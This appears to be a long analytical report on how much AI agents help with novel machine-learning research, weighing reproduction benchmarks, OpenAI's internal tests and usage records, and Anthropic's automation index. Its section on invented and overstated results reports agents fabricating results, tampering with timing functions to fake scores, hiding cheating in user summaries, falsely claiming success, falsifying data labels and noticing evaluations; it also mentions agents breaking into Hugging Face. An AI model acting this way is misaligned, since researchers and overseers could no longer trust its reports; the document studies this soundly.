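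Testing a model on papers published after its training cutoff rules out memorised code, but if it scores lower on them than on older papers, the newer methods may simply be harder. Comparing two models helps separate these explanations. Suppose model A's training data ends in 2024 and model B's in 2025. B scores 10 points higher than A on papers from 2023, which both could have trained on, and 25 points higher on papers from early 2025, which only B could have trained on. B's general superiority accounts for roughly 10 points of the second gap, so exposure to the newer papers probably accounts for the other 15. A lab researcher's unpublished method is like a paper that neither model has trained on.

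Such tests also lose their novelty quickly. *SciReplicate-Bench* used papers from 2024 to reduce the chance that models had already learned the code, but the training data for models built in 2026 may well include those papers.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a much longer job. Each agent had to rebuild the experiments in one of 20 papers from the 2024 ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, without using the authors' code. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 requirements, which cover whether the right code exists, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. A model marked each requirement as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share met.

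In April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0 percent, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 percent and four other models scored below 10 percent. Most of the models often stopped early, treating the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. When the researchers removed the option to stop and told o1 to work in small steps, its score rose to 24.4 percent. The papers were the same, so their novelty cannot explain the 11-point gain. In a version that graded only the code, not whether it ran, o1 scored 43.4 percent.

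A comparison with people also suggests that o1 had trouble with long tasks. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs, and who could use AI assistants, scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. On the same papers, o1 scored 26.6 percent. On a slightly larger set, o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours. Even the people met fewer than half of the requirements, so the task was hard for experts too.

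Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Code*, came closer to testing whether such code helps a researcher. Their system, PaperCoder, plans the whole project, works out what each file has to do, and then writes the files in order. When researchers judged code generated from their own papers, 92 percent of them called PaperCoder's code helpful, and 88 percent of its repositories ranked above those of rival systems. When the code crashed, fixing it required changes to 0.81 percent of the lines on average. These results don't show how much time the code would save, because a researcher may spend hours checking whether the method is right before making a quick repair. The main set of 90 papers also favoured AI, because the team chose papers with fairly short code that GPT-4o had rated highly.

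More recent agents can do much more of this kind of work. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 papers from many sciences, so its scores are not directly comparable with *PaperBench*'s. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra earned 59 percent of the available credit on average and Claude Fable 5.1 earned 58 percent. GPT-6 Astra passed the 90 percent mark, which counts as a full reproduction, on only 13 papers. It scored about 73 percent on modelling and 69 percent on execution, but 53 percent on validation. A researcher could therefore get a mostly working program and still have to check whether it reproduces the main result.

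### With and without the authors' code

*PaperBench* always withheld the original code, so it cannot show how much the code would have helped. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference by what their authors had released, and gave agents everything available. The agents had to reproduce one result from each paper to within a set margin.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
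| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, without weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code, though the data was public | 33 | 15% |

Every agent did worst where it had to write the method itself. This result would be expected if novelty were the obstacle, but the three groups contain different papers, and authors who release no code may also describe their methods less fully. A better comparison would remove code from the same paper in stages. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, AutoExperiment, that does this by hiding up to five functions in the working code of four papers.

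Even when it had all the code, data and weights, and so had no new method to write, the best agent failed on 59 percent of papers. Some agents measured the wrong model or could not install the software, while others ran the right experiment but got a result outside the margin. Nobody tried the same reproductions by hand, so some of those misses may be due to chance or to errors in the papers. The study tested no agents that run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and it gave each agent only one attempt at each paper.

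Computing power was rarely the limit, since failed attempts used 29 percent of their allowance on average. Agents' most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. This happened in 63 of 400 runs, 38 of them on papers without code. Successful runs that rebuilt a method usually checked the new part before using much computing power on it.

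A researcher can demand such checks, and some workflows now enforce them. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes one that turns each claim in a paper into a target and does not let the agent finish until its files contain evidence for every target. In twelve runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 targets. Repeated runs on the same paper used different targets and differed in numerical accuracy, so matching every target does not guarantee a perfect reproduction. But the result suggests that careless checking causes some of the failures that people might blame on novelty.

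In a much larger effort, ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to choose a paper from that year's conference and have a coding agent test its claims between July 15 and August 2. According to a summary of a post by Abid, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers, and participants fully reproduced 266 of them, or 12 percent.

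These papers were so recent that many of the agents had probably never seen their code. However, the low rate of full reproduction may reflect limited money more than novelty. The organisers offered the first 750 applicants 20 dollars each in computing credit, which buys ten hours on one chip at the price Salunkhe and colleagues assume. Some of their own reproductions were allowed 96 hours. Some of the papers may also have been wrong, since 23 percent had at least one claim that a participant disproved or contested. The challenge had no group working without agents, so it can't measure how much agents sped up the work, but volunteers checked thousands of papers in a few weeks, and most of them had presumably not written the papers they checked.

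### Methods that nobody had built before

All of these reproduction tests used methods that had already worked for someone. In *Language Modeling by Language Models*, Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025) had agents invent and build new language-model architectures that had no earlier implementation. In their system, Genesys, one agent proposes a change to an existing design and another criticises it. If the proposal passes this review, other agents write the code one unit at a time, and a program checks each unit before they continue. One check looks for the kind of bug that made the loss suspiciously low in the earlier example of the rule for skipping comparisons.

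This procedure raised the share of designs with valid code by about 86 percentage points compared with asking a model for the whole design at once. Both approaches had to produce new architectures, so most of the failures with the simpler approach must have come from the size of the job and the lack of checks along the way. The researchers trained and tested 1,062 designs from Genesys, and the best outperformed GPT-2, Mamba2 and other known architectures on six of nine common benchmarks. The models were small, with at most 350 million weights.

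The result supports the view that new methods consist mostly of familiar parts, because Genesys changes or recombines units of earlier designs. It is weaker evidence that an AI assistant could code a researcher's own idea, because Genesys could abandon a design that proved too hard to code and try another, while a researcher usually wants one particular design.

Inventing a method that beats the best human one is much harder than writing valid code for a new method. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) had agents design their own methods for six established machine-learning tasks. They matched or beat the best human result in 10 of 72 experiments, and 8 of those 10 were on one task, GoEmotions. On a forecasting task, the best agent's error was 34.7 percent higher than the best human method's. These scores depend on the quality of both the idea and the code. To separate the two, the researchers could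 have given the same agents a description of the best human method and asked them to implement it. If the agents then matched the human result, their weakness would be in choosing ideas, which a researcher can do for them.

### Unusual tasks with five attempts

WeirdML uses machine-learning tasks that differ from the standard ones, so a model cannot simply repeat a well-known solution. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on WeirdML's second version with progress on a general capability index, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of tasks that models can complete. Progress on the other three measures sped up when reasoning models appeared, and has been roughly two to three times as fast among these models as among earlier ones, but a single straight line best fitted the WeirdML results.

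This could mean that recent training has helped less with unusual work than with familiar work. Such a gap would follow from Wei's argument about verification if labs have trained their models mainly on tasks with standard automatic checks. But WeirdML also gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that these limits may explain the result, because recent training has concentrated on other ways of working. The data from before reasoning models also covers only about a year, so a real change in speed could be hard to detect.

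Steady progress has still brought models to high scores on WeirdML. The Aggregate Digest (2026) listed averages of 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.9 for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. These scores are strong evidence against the claim that current models fail at machine-learning tasks simply because the tasks are unusual, although every WeirdML task has an automatic score and many research questions do not. The scores don't show why the trend was slower. Testing that would require giving models of different ages ordinary machine-learning tasks under the same restrictions, with five attempts and no tools. If progress on those tasks also followed a straight line, the restrictions would be the more likely cause, and they matter little to a researcher whose agent can run its code as often as it needs to.

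## Tests on unpublished problems and on judging results

Even when a test is built from papers published after a model's training cutoff, an agent that can browse the web may find the answers during the test. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the report on abilities and risks that OpenAI published alongside the model, gives the example of hacking exercises, where a model may come across part of a solution without looking for it. OpenAI concludes that only tests that have never been published are certain to be free of such leaks.

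Labs can make tests of this kind from their own work. They still have to keep the answers out of their private training data, since a lab can train a model on its own code.

### Private code and private bugs

OpenAI built one such test from pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The agent receives an internal repository as it was before an employee made a change, along with a written description of what the change should do. It then edits the files, and the attempt succeeds only if the result passes every hidden test for that task. In April 2025, OpenAI reported success rates of 44 percent for o3 and 39 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI disabled web browsing during the test so that its internal code could not leak onto the internet.

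The same two models scored nearly perfectly on 18 coding problems like those in OpenAI's job interviews. Those problems are self-contained and take about an hour, so success on them did not fully carry over to changes in a real codebase. Unfamiliar code is only one possible reason for the weaker results there. OpenAI suspected that an earlier model, o3-mini, had done badly on the pull requests because it followed instructions poorly and misformatted its tool commands.

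OpenAI-Proof Q&A is much harder. It consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs. The model gets the code and the records of the runs and must explain what went wrong. The problem might be a subtle bug, an unexpected drop in performance or a strange pattern in the training measurements.

The table shows how OpenAI's models did on both tests and on a later test that uses bugs from internal research experiments. Where OpenAI's text compares models without stating a score, the table gives the comparison.

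| Model | Date | Pull requests | Proof Q&A | Research debugging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Highest so far | 2% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Highest so far | 8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | Highest so far | No higher than 8% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | Same as GPT-5.2 Thinking | About 8% | – |
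| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Close to GPT-5.2-Codex (new version) | 5.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Slightly above earlier models (new version) | No higher than 5.8% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Dropped | Dropped | Above GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Dropped | Dropped | 78% |

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes Monorepo-Bench, the new version of the pull-request test. It has the same format but uses one large internal repository, so its scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. By July 2026, models were doing so well on it that OpenAI replaced it with harder tasks. On Proof Q&A, by contrast, OpenAI reported 2 percent for GPT-5, and the best score in any later card was 8 percent, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

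Both tests let the model read private code, so lack of access cannot explain the difference. The earlier example of a rule for skipping comparisons in long documents illustrates a possible reason. A pull-request task might ask the agent to add a setting that applies the rule only in every second layer of a model. Someone has already decided what to change, and a test can show whether the setting works. In a Proof Q&A problem, a large run using the rule might have begun to fall behind the previous one after three weeks. The cause could be the rule, the data, a faulty chip or an unrelated change by another team. The model has to work out which records matter and when the evidence is strong enough to settle on an explanation.

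OpenAI also chose the problems differently for Proof Q&A, which contains only problems that took a team more than a day to solve. Its low scores therefore measure performance on the worst bottlenecks in the company's research and are weak evidence about performance in a normal week. The problems require diagnosis more than invention, so Proof Q&A is a better test of how well AI handles private context and ambiguous evidence than of how well it handles new methods.

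With 20 problems, small differences between models mean little. A score of 5.8 percent equals 1.16 problems, so it must be an average over repeated attempts, and it is less than half a problem below the 8 percent score. Scores also depend on which problems are chosen. If a model could solve one in ten of all such bottlenecks, a random set of 20 would have about a 12 percent chance of containing none that it could solve. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its usual confidence intervals ignore this uncertainty because they reflect only how much results vary between attempts at the same problems. The intervals can therefore be too narrow when a test is small, especially when scores are near zero.

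Proof Q&A had a more serious flaw. OpenAI dropped it after a review found that some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test's conditions. If half of the 20 problems were impossible, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score on the rest would be 16 percent, which is still low. About 16 would have to be impossible for its score on the others to come near o3's 44 percent on pull requests. So the flaw probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it makes the exact scores unreliable.

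The debugging test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 percent on it, according to OpenAI, but scored no higher than 5.8 percent on Proof Q&A. Outsiders have never seen the problems in either test, so being unpublished does not by itself make a problem unsolvable for the model. The Proof Q&A problems were probably harder to diagnose, and some had no solution that a model could reach.

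In the debugging test, GPT-5.5 was also less reliable on bugs that would have taken an experienced researcher longer, by OpenAI's rough estimates. For this comparison, an answer passed if it gave any help that would get the researcher moving again, even a partial explanation. This is a closer measure of speedup than most benchmark scores, because someone who learns which of five components is faulty can save an afternoon without a complete fix. But OpenAI did not time researchers with and without the model's answers, so the result can't show how many hours they would save.

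In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 78 percent, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. Treating the bugs as a random sample gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Even the low end of that range is well above GPT-5.5's score five months earlier. The score was still below the level OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability, which it defines as matching a strong mid-career research engineer.

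Every problem in the test comes from an experiment with a fault that researchers later found and repaired. Real debugging is harder in one respect, because a researcher with a disappointing result often doesn't know whether there is a bug or the idea is bad. Six additional tasks come closer to that situation. In these, the model examines research experiments that contained misbehaving models or faulty training environments, and it isn't told what to look for.

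OpenAI also tests whether agents can write fast code for its own hardware. The task is to write a kernel (a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a chip) that runs faster than a given version. The agent has reference materials and can test its code for speed and correctness. OpenAI describes the performance of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra as strong. This is a good test of private context alone, because the hardware is unfamiliar but the goal is clear. The result fits the earlier argument that missing knowledge is a much smaller obstacle when an agent can read the documentation, run its code and see what failed.

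OpenAI chose the problems for all these tests and graded the answers, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without access to its code. The company has a reason to want high scores, which it can use to advertise the model, and a reason to want low ones, because reaching the High level would oblige it to apply stricter security. The large differences between tests are therefore more informative than a gain of a few points from one model to the next.

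### Rediscovering an unpublished result

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes asking the model to rediscover an unpublished machine-learning result within a time limit. This task is closer to invention than fixing a bug or speeding up a kernel, which rarely requires a new method. The model missed the final insight. The task was also unusually easy to verify, so it tested whether the model could find a new method, with little of the ambiguity about results that new ideas often bring.

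Wei's argument about verification implies that the model would have had more trouble with an equally original idea whose benefit appeared only in a large training run. Somebody had also already solved the task, so it was known to have a good answer, whereas a researcher starting a new project doesn't know whether there is one.

The task measured unaided discovery, so it does not show how much time an agent would save a researcher who already had the central idea. One task is also too few to estimate how often a model would find such insights.

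### Choosing between research ideas

Choosing which experiment to run is a large part of research taste. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a narrow form of this skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave a model descriptions of two research ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Every pair has a winner, so random guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

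The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and combined it with a system that searches for related work. The combined system picked the winner in 77 percent of 1,585 pairs published after the model's training cutoff. OpenAI's o3, which had no special training for the task, did no better than chance, even with the same search system.

To compare the trained system with people, the team recruited 25 experts to judge pairs from language-processing research. The experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the system was right 64.4 percent of the time. Predicting results from a short description is hard for anyone, so o3's failure is weak evidence that AI has worse taste than researchers do. Researchers also normally have more information than these experts had, because they can run a small pilot, ask a colleague or draw on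 years of work with the same model.

Published papers are an unrepresentative sample of ideas because failed ones seldom appear in print. The team therefore also tested the system on unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI, and it was right 63.6 percent of the time. This result bears most directly on novelty because no paper about these ideas existed for the system to find or learn from. The experts' 48.9 percent comes from published ideas, so the two figures are not directly comparable. With fewer than about 50 pairs of ideas, a score of 63.6 percent would not be clearly different from guessing by the usual statistical standard.

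If the figure holds up, the improvement is useful but modest. A researcher who could test only one idea from each of 100 pairs would choose the better one about 64 times with the system, instead of about 50 by guessing. That saves computing power and time. A lab could also train such a system on its own past experiments, including unpublished failures, and ordinary firms do not have that data. But the system only ranks other people's ideas by benchmark scores. It does not judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing or whether a gain will last in a much larger model.

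Coming up with good ideas is a different skill. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had natural language processing researchers and an AI system write proposals on the same topics. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, rated the AI's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. More than 100 researchers took part as writers or reviewers.

A proposal can sound original and still fail, so the team then had the ideas carried out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea written by either a person or the AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

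Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI's earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Researchers were assigned to ideas at random, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain the result. But the study included only 43 projects, and one person's skill or luck can strongly affect a project's outcome.

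The reviewers in the first study had misjudged the proposals too, since they gave high ratings to ideas that later did worse. Outcome ambiguity therefore affects people who judge ideas as well as the AI that writes them. An impressive list of AI proposals may take a lab more time than it saves if someone has to spend weeks on each one to find out which are good. However, the study used an AI system from 2024, and current agents can try out an idea on a small scale before they recommend it, which should weed out many proposals that look good but don't work.

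Agents that run their own experiments still have trouble deciding what to try. In one of OpenAI's 2026 tests, an agent has five hours and one chip to improve a small language model on a particular benchmark. It chooses the data and training method, and uses interim results to plan its next steps. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5, but it often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. Models allowed to reason for longer sometimes tuned their work too closely to the evaluation, which lowered their final performance. The methods and data for this task are public, so the weakness is in choosing experiments and cannot be due to a lack of private context.

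### Invented and overstated results

An agent can also run a reasonable experiment and then misreport what happened. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 open-ended research tasks based on workshops at leading machine-learning conferences. Agents had to develop an idea, test it and write a paper. In about 80 percent of cases, the coding agents produced experimental results that were invented or otherwise invalid.

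A calculation with invented times shows how much this could matter. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher ten hours by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends one hour explaining the experiment and two hours checking the report, then redoes the work by hand if the results are invalid.

| Share of invalid reports | Average time with the agent | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4 hours | 2.5 |
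| 30% | 6 hours | 1.7 |
| 80% | 11 hours | 0.9 |

At the rate Chen and colleagues found, the agent would slow the researcher down. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for daily work, because a researcher who catches a false result can usually send the agent back to fix it. The agents in *MLR-Bench* also had to produce a complete paper without supervision, which may have made them more likely to fill gaps with made-up numbers. A researcher who asks for one experiment and checks the logs leaves less room for made-up results.

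Agents can also produce a false result by interfering with the measurement. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked o3 to make a calculation run faster on a chip. OpenAI reports that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. One method was to replace the timing functions so that they recorded an implausibly short time. The task had a clear numerical goal, so uncertainty about what counted as success cannot explain the tampering. An automatic score protects researchers from false results only if the agent can't change how the score is calculated.

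This problem persisted as models improved. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it detected so much cheating that it did not consider its estimate of the model's ability reliable. OpenAI suggests that training the model to be more persistent may be partly responsible, since a model that keeps trying to finish a task may go beyond the rules. The same persistence is useful when a researcher leaves an agent to work on a difficult experiment overnight.

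Impossible tasks are especially useful for testing whether a model reports its results accurately, because any claim of success must be false. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. According to OpenAI, the model falsely reported completing it in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex, two older and less capable models.

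The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a similar test with machine-learning experiments, in which it told models to aim for impossibly good scores. GPT-5.6 Sol often omitted or played down its cheating in its summary for the user, even though it had called the same methods cheating in its private reasoning. A researcher who reads only the summary could therefore mistake a false result for a breakthrough. The instructions put unusual pressure on the model, so the test does not show how often this happens when a researcher asks for an honest comparison.

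Apollo also tested what models do with research data when they may have a reason to change it. In a simulated study of the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. OpenAI reports that the newer Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models, and Astra falsified nothing. But in some cases where it had falsified labels, it repeated the false claims or withheld a correction when asked about them afterwards.

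The drop from 36 percent to 0.17 percent is far too large to be due to chance. But Apollo does not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence of how it would act elsewhere. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and in 41 to 51 percent of samples across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. The rate depended on how long the model could reason.

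These experiments test whether agents report results honestly more than whether they interpret them well. In most of them, a careful person with the full records could tell that the result was false. But when a gain of 0.3 percent may be due to chance, an agent could report every number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A lab could compare how well agents and researchers interpret such results without paying for new large runs, by having both judge the records of old small-scale experiments whose results at scale it already knows.

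## What usage records inside the labs show

OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of what their own staff ask agents to do in ordinary work, and both companies published figures based on these records in the second half of 2026. Unlike the tests described so far, which used tasks chosen to study a model, the records cover real work on private code, including questions that nobody had answered yet. But researchers decide which tasks to give an agent, so the records don't cover a random sample of research.

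Agent use grew quickly. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices outside customers pay. The research organisation's agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. By October, the median had reached $2,400 a day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average running time of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the increase in dollars may come from more expensive models or changes in how agents behave.

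Researchers can stop using a tool that wastes their time, so heavy use is some evidence that agents help with something. It is weak evidence about novel work, because OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its averages therefore combine people who test new architectures with people whose work is closer to ordinary software engineering.

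### From agent sessions to success rates

For its September report, OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents produced into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Every kind of activity grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

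That small share fits the view that agents contribute little to research taste, and OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. However, tokens are a poor measure of value. An agent might write 500 tokens of advice on which of two experiments to run, then 500,000 tokens of code, tests and corrections for the chosen one. Planning would make up about 0.1 percent of the output even if the advice saved the researcher a week. The share could also be low because researchers prefer to make these decisions themselves and so seldom ask for advice.

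OpenAI measured how often agents succeeded using a classifier that is itself an AI agent. It grouped tasks by the estimated time each would take a person, a rough measure of difficulty. The success rates cover tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground truth, meaning evidence of what actually happened. OpenAI also tracked how often a researcher had to intervene.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to add the rule for skipping comparisons to a small model and start a training run. The classifier might find that the run started and used the rule correctly, and count the task as a success. If the researcher had to point out the indexing error, it would count as a success with an intervention. But suppose the researcher then asks whether a gain of 0.3 percent is real, the agent recommends dropping the idea, and nobody tests it at a larger scale. No one could tell from the records whether the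 advice was right.

OpenAI left such uncertain outcomes out of its September charts. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the classifier finds that 40 succeeded and 20 failed, but it cannot determine the outcome of the other 40. The chart would show a success rate of 67 percent (40 of the 60 clear cases), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

The Rundown AI notes that the exclusion limits how broadly readers can interpret the charts. The charts likely leave out many of the tasks whose outcomes are most ambiguous. They also omit any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which could remove unusual work that only a few people do.

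The estimated time does not show whether a task is novel either. A person might take three hours to move old experiment scripts to a new version of the training software, or to write the first working version of a new rule. Both tasks would fall into the same group, although only the second involves a new method.

### Results by length and kind of task

OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the figures are not a direct continuation of the September charts. The November figures measure unaided success, and the table gives them as EconoTimes reports them.

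| Tasks | Period | Unaided success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours of human work | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 1 August to 18 October 2026 | 25% |

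These rates understate how often agents were useful, because a task can also succeed with some help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. If half of the successes in that group still needed one in October, agents would have succeeded at about 70 percent of the tasks, with or without help. That figure combines two methods and two periods, so it only illustrates how large the gap between unaided and total success could be.

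As with the invalid reports in *MLR-Bench*, the speedup depends on how long a researcher spends explaining tasks, checking results and redoing failures by hand. Suppose, using invented times, that a three-hour task takes half an hour to explain and check. An unaided success rate of 23 percent then gives a speedup of 3 / (0.5 + 0.77 × 3) = 1.07, and a rate of 46 percent gives 1.42. If the researcher could also rescue half of the remaining failures with another half-hour of guidance each, the speedup would rise to 2.1. In this example, doubling the success rate turns an agent that saves almost no time into one that saves a substantial amount, and rescuing failed attempts also makes a large difference.

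The difference between 79 and 25 percent is more informative about novelty than the overall rates. Monitoring a run means reading measurements from the lab's own models through its own tools. Much of the inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, is also private. If private context were the main obstacle, agents should have done badly at both tasks.

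New methods and ambiguous outcomes do not obviously explain the low rate for serving code either. Engineers can measure whether a server gives the same answers faster, though a new architecture may need new code to run efficiently. The rate may also be low because the code has to work across many machines, or because the tasks were longer. Agents therefore seem to have trouble with some work for reasons that have little to do with new ideas.

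The high rate for monitoring may also overstate the agents' ability. If 70 of 100 runs had no problem, an agent that always reported that everything was fine would be right 70 times. If the classifier counted those reports as successes, a rate of 79 percent could mean that the agent caught only 9 of the 30 real problems. Finding a problem is also easier than explaining it, as the low scores on OpenAI-Proof Q&A suggest.

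OpenAI's work on its serving systems shows a similar contrast between finding a fault and repairing it. *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* (2026) describes workflows in which Codex agents respond to an alert, look for the root cause of a slowdown and then try to fix it. An adversarial review tests the diagnosis before the repair. The agents can evidently find their way around a private system well enough to investigate it, but OpenAI's engineers call the repair the hard part.

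### Asking agents about private infrastructure

Staff told OpenAI that agents excel at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure. This is close to the opposite of what the argument from private context implies, which is that agents should be least useful with a lab's own tools because no public training data describes them. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to spend the time improving other systems.

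The number of new posts per day also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those questions. Meanwhile, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose, and in August 2026 it reached its highest level in records going back to January 2025. More experiments would normally mean more broken experiments and more requests for help, which makes the fall in posts more striking.

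This evidence is useful because it reflects what researchers did, whereas a researcher who praises an agent in an interview might be mistaken about how much time it saved. When an agent cannot fix a stuck experiment, the researcher has a strong reason to ask a colleague, so an agent that solves the problem saves the colleague's time too. The benefit may be especially large at a lab, because a web search cannot explain an error in software that no outsider has seen.

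Other explanations are possible. The infrastructure may have become more reliable, its documentation may have improved, or researchers may have moved their questions to private messages. OpenAI also had much more computing power in 2026 than in 2025, which could account for some of the extra experiments. The company did not compare researchers who had agents with similar researchers without them. To separate these explanations, it could count how often experiments broke and how long they stayed broken. If breakdowns remained common but researchers resolved them sooner and with fewer questions to colleagues, better infrastructure could not be the whole explanation.

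Even if agents caused the entire fall, the evidence mainly covers private context that an agent can read, such as the code, error message and settings of a failed run. People would rarely use a support channel for broken software to ask what colleagues remember of past experiments. The fall is therefore good evidence that agents can cope with unfamiliar code and tools, but little evidence about undocumented research experience.

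### Why success on delegated tasks can mislead

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents between March and October, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent does not measure how much the agents improved. The invented example below shows two very different changes leading to the same result when researchers delegate both familiar and new tasks, each of which would take a person two to four hours.

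| | Share of delegated tasks that are familiar | Success on familiar tasks | Success on new tasks | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 26% | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| October, if only the choice of tasks changed | 72% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| October, if agents improved and researchers gave them more new work | 12% | 90% | 40% | 46% |

If only the choice of tasks changed, the agents are as good as they were in March, but researchers have learned what agents can do and now give them less new work. In the other case, agents are four times as successful on new tasks, but the overall rate shows little of this improvement because researchers now trust them with much harder work. Someone who saw only the overall rates could not tell the two cases apart.

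Some evidence suggests the agents did improve. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's fixed set of research bugs, and because the bugs were the same, researchers' choice of tasks cannot explain the gain. OpenAI also reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level tasks that take longer, which would tend to lower the overall success rate. But this shift does not show that tasks within each time band became harder or more novel.

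OpenAI's work was also changing for other reasons. The company estimated that the workweeks its staff put into safety and alignment research rose by 77 percent between January and September. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI connected this rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A change of this size can alter the mix of delegated tasks even if nobody gets better at choosing what to delegate.

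A harder problem is that usage records omit the tasks researchers never delegate, which may include the most novel ones. Suppose a team gives agents 60 of its 100 tasks, and they complete 46 percent of those, or about 28 tasks. The records would then be consistent with a success rate across all 100 tasks anywhere from about 28 percent, if agents would have failed at all 40 remaining tasks, to about 68 percent, if they would have completed all 40.

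Agents would not necessarily fail at the tasks researchers keep for themselves. A researcher might keep a task because it is enjoyable, because explaining it would take longer than doing it, or because security rules bar agents from the data. Success on delegated tasks is also not evidence of how well agents would do on the rest. A researcher who keeps a task may still ask an agent to find an old result or explain an error, so agents can speed up a task that doesn't count as delegated.

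OpenAI could test whether the agents improved or researchers just got better at choosing tasks for them by giving the October model the tasks from March, with the code restored to its earlier state. To learn about the work that researchers keep for themselves, it could ask them to list their tasks for the week in advance and rate how new each one is, then randomly choose which tasks an agent tries first. Researchers might reasonably refuse to include a decision about a very expensive training run, but they could include many of the smaller tasks that lead up to it.

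### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's index is less exposed to this problem because it starts from a sample of all kinds of model-development work instead of from tasks given to agents. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own model, Claude, carries out. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index, together with measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

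*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. According to The Rundown AI, the index gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time.

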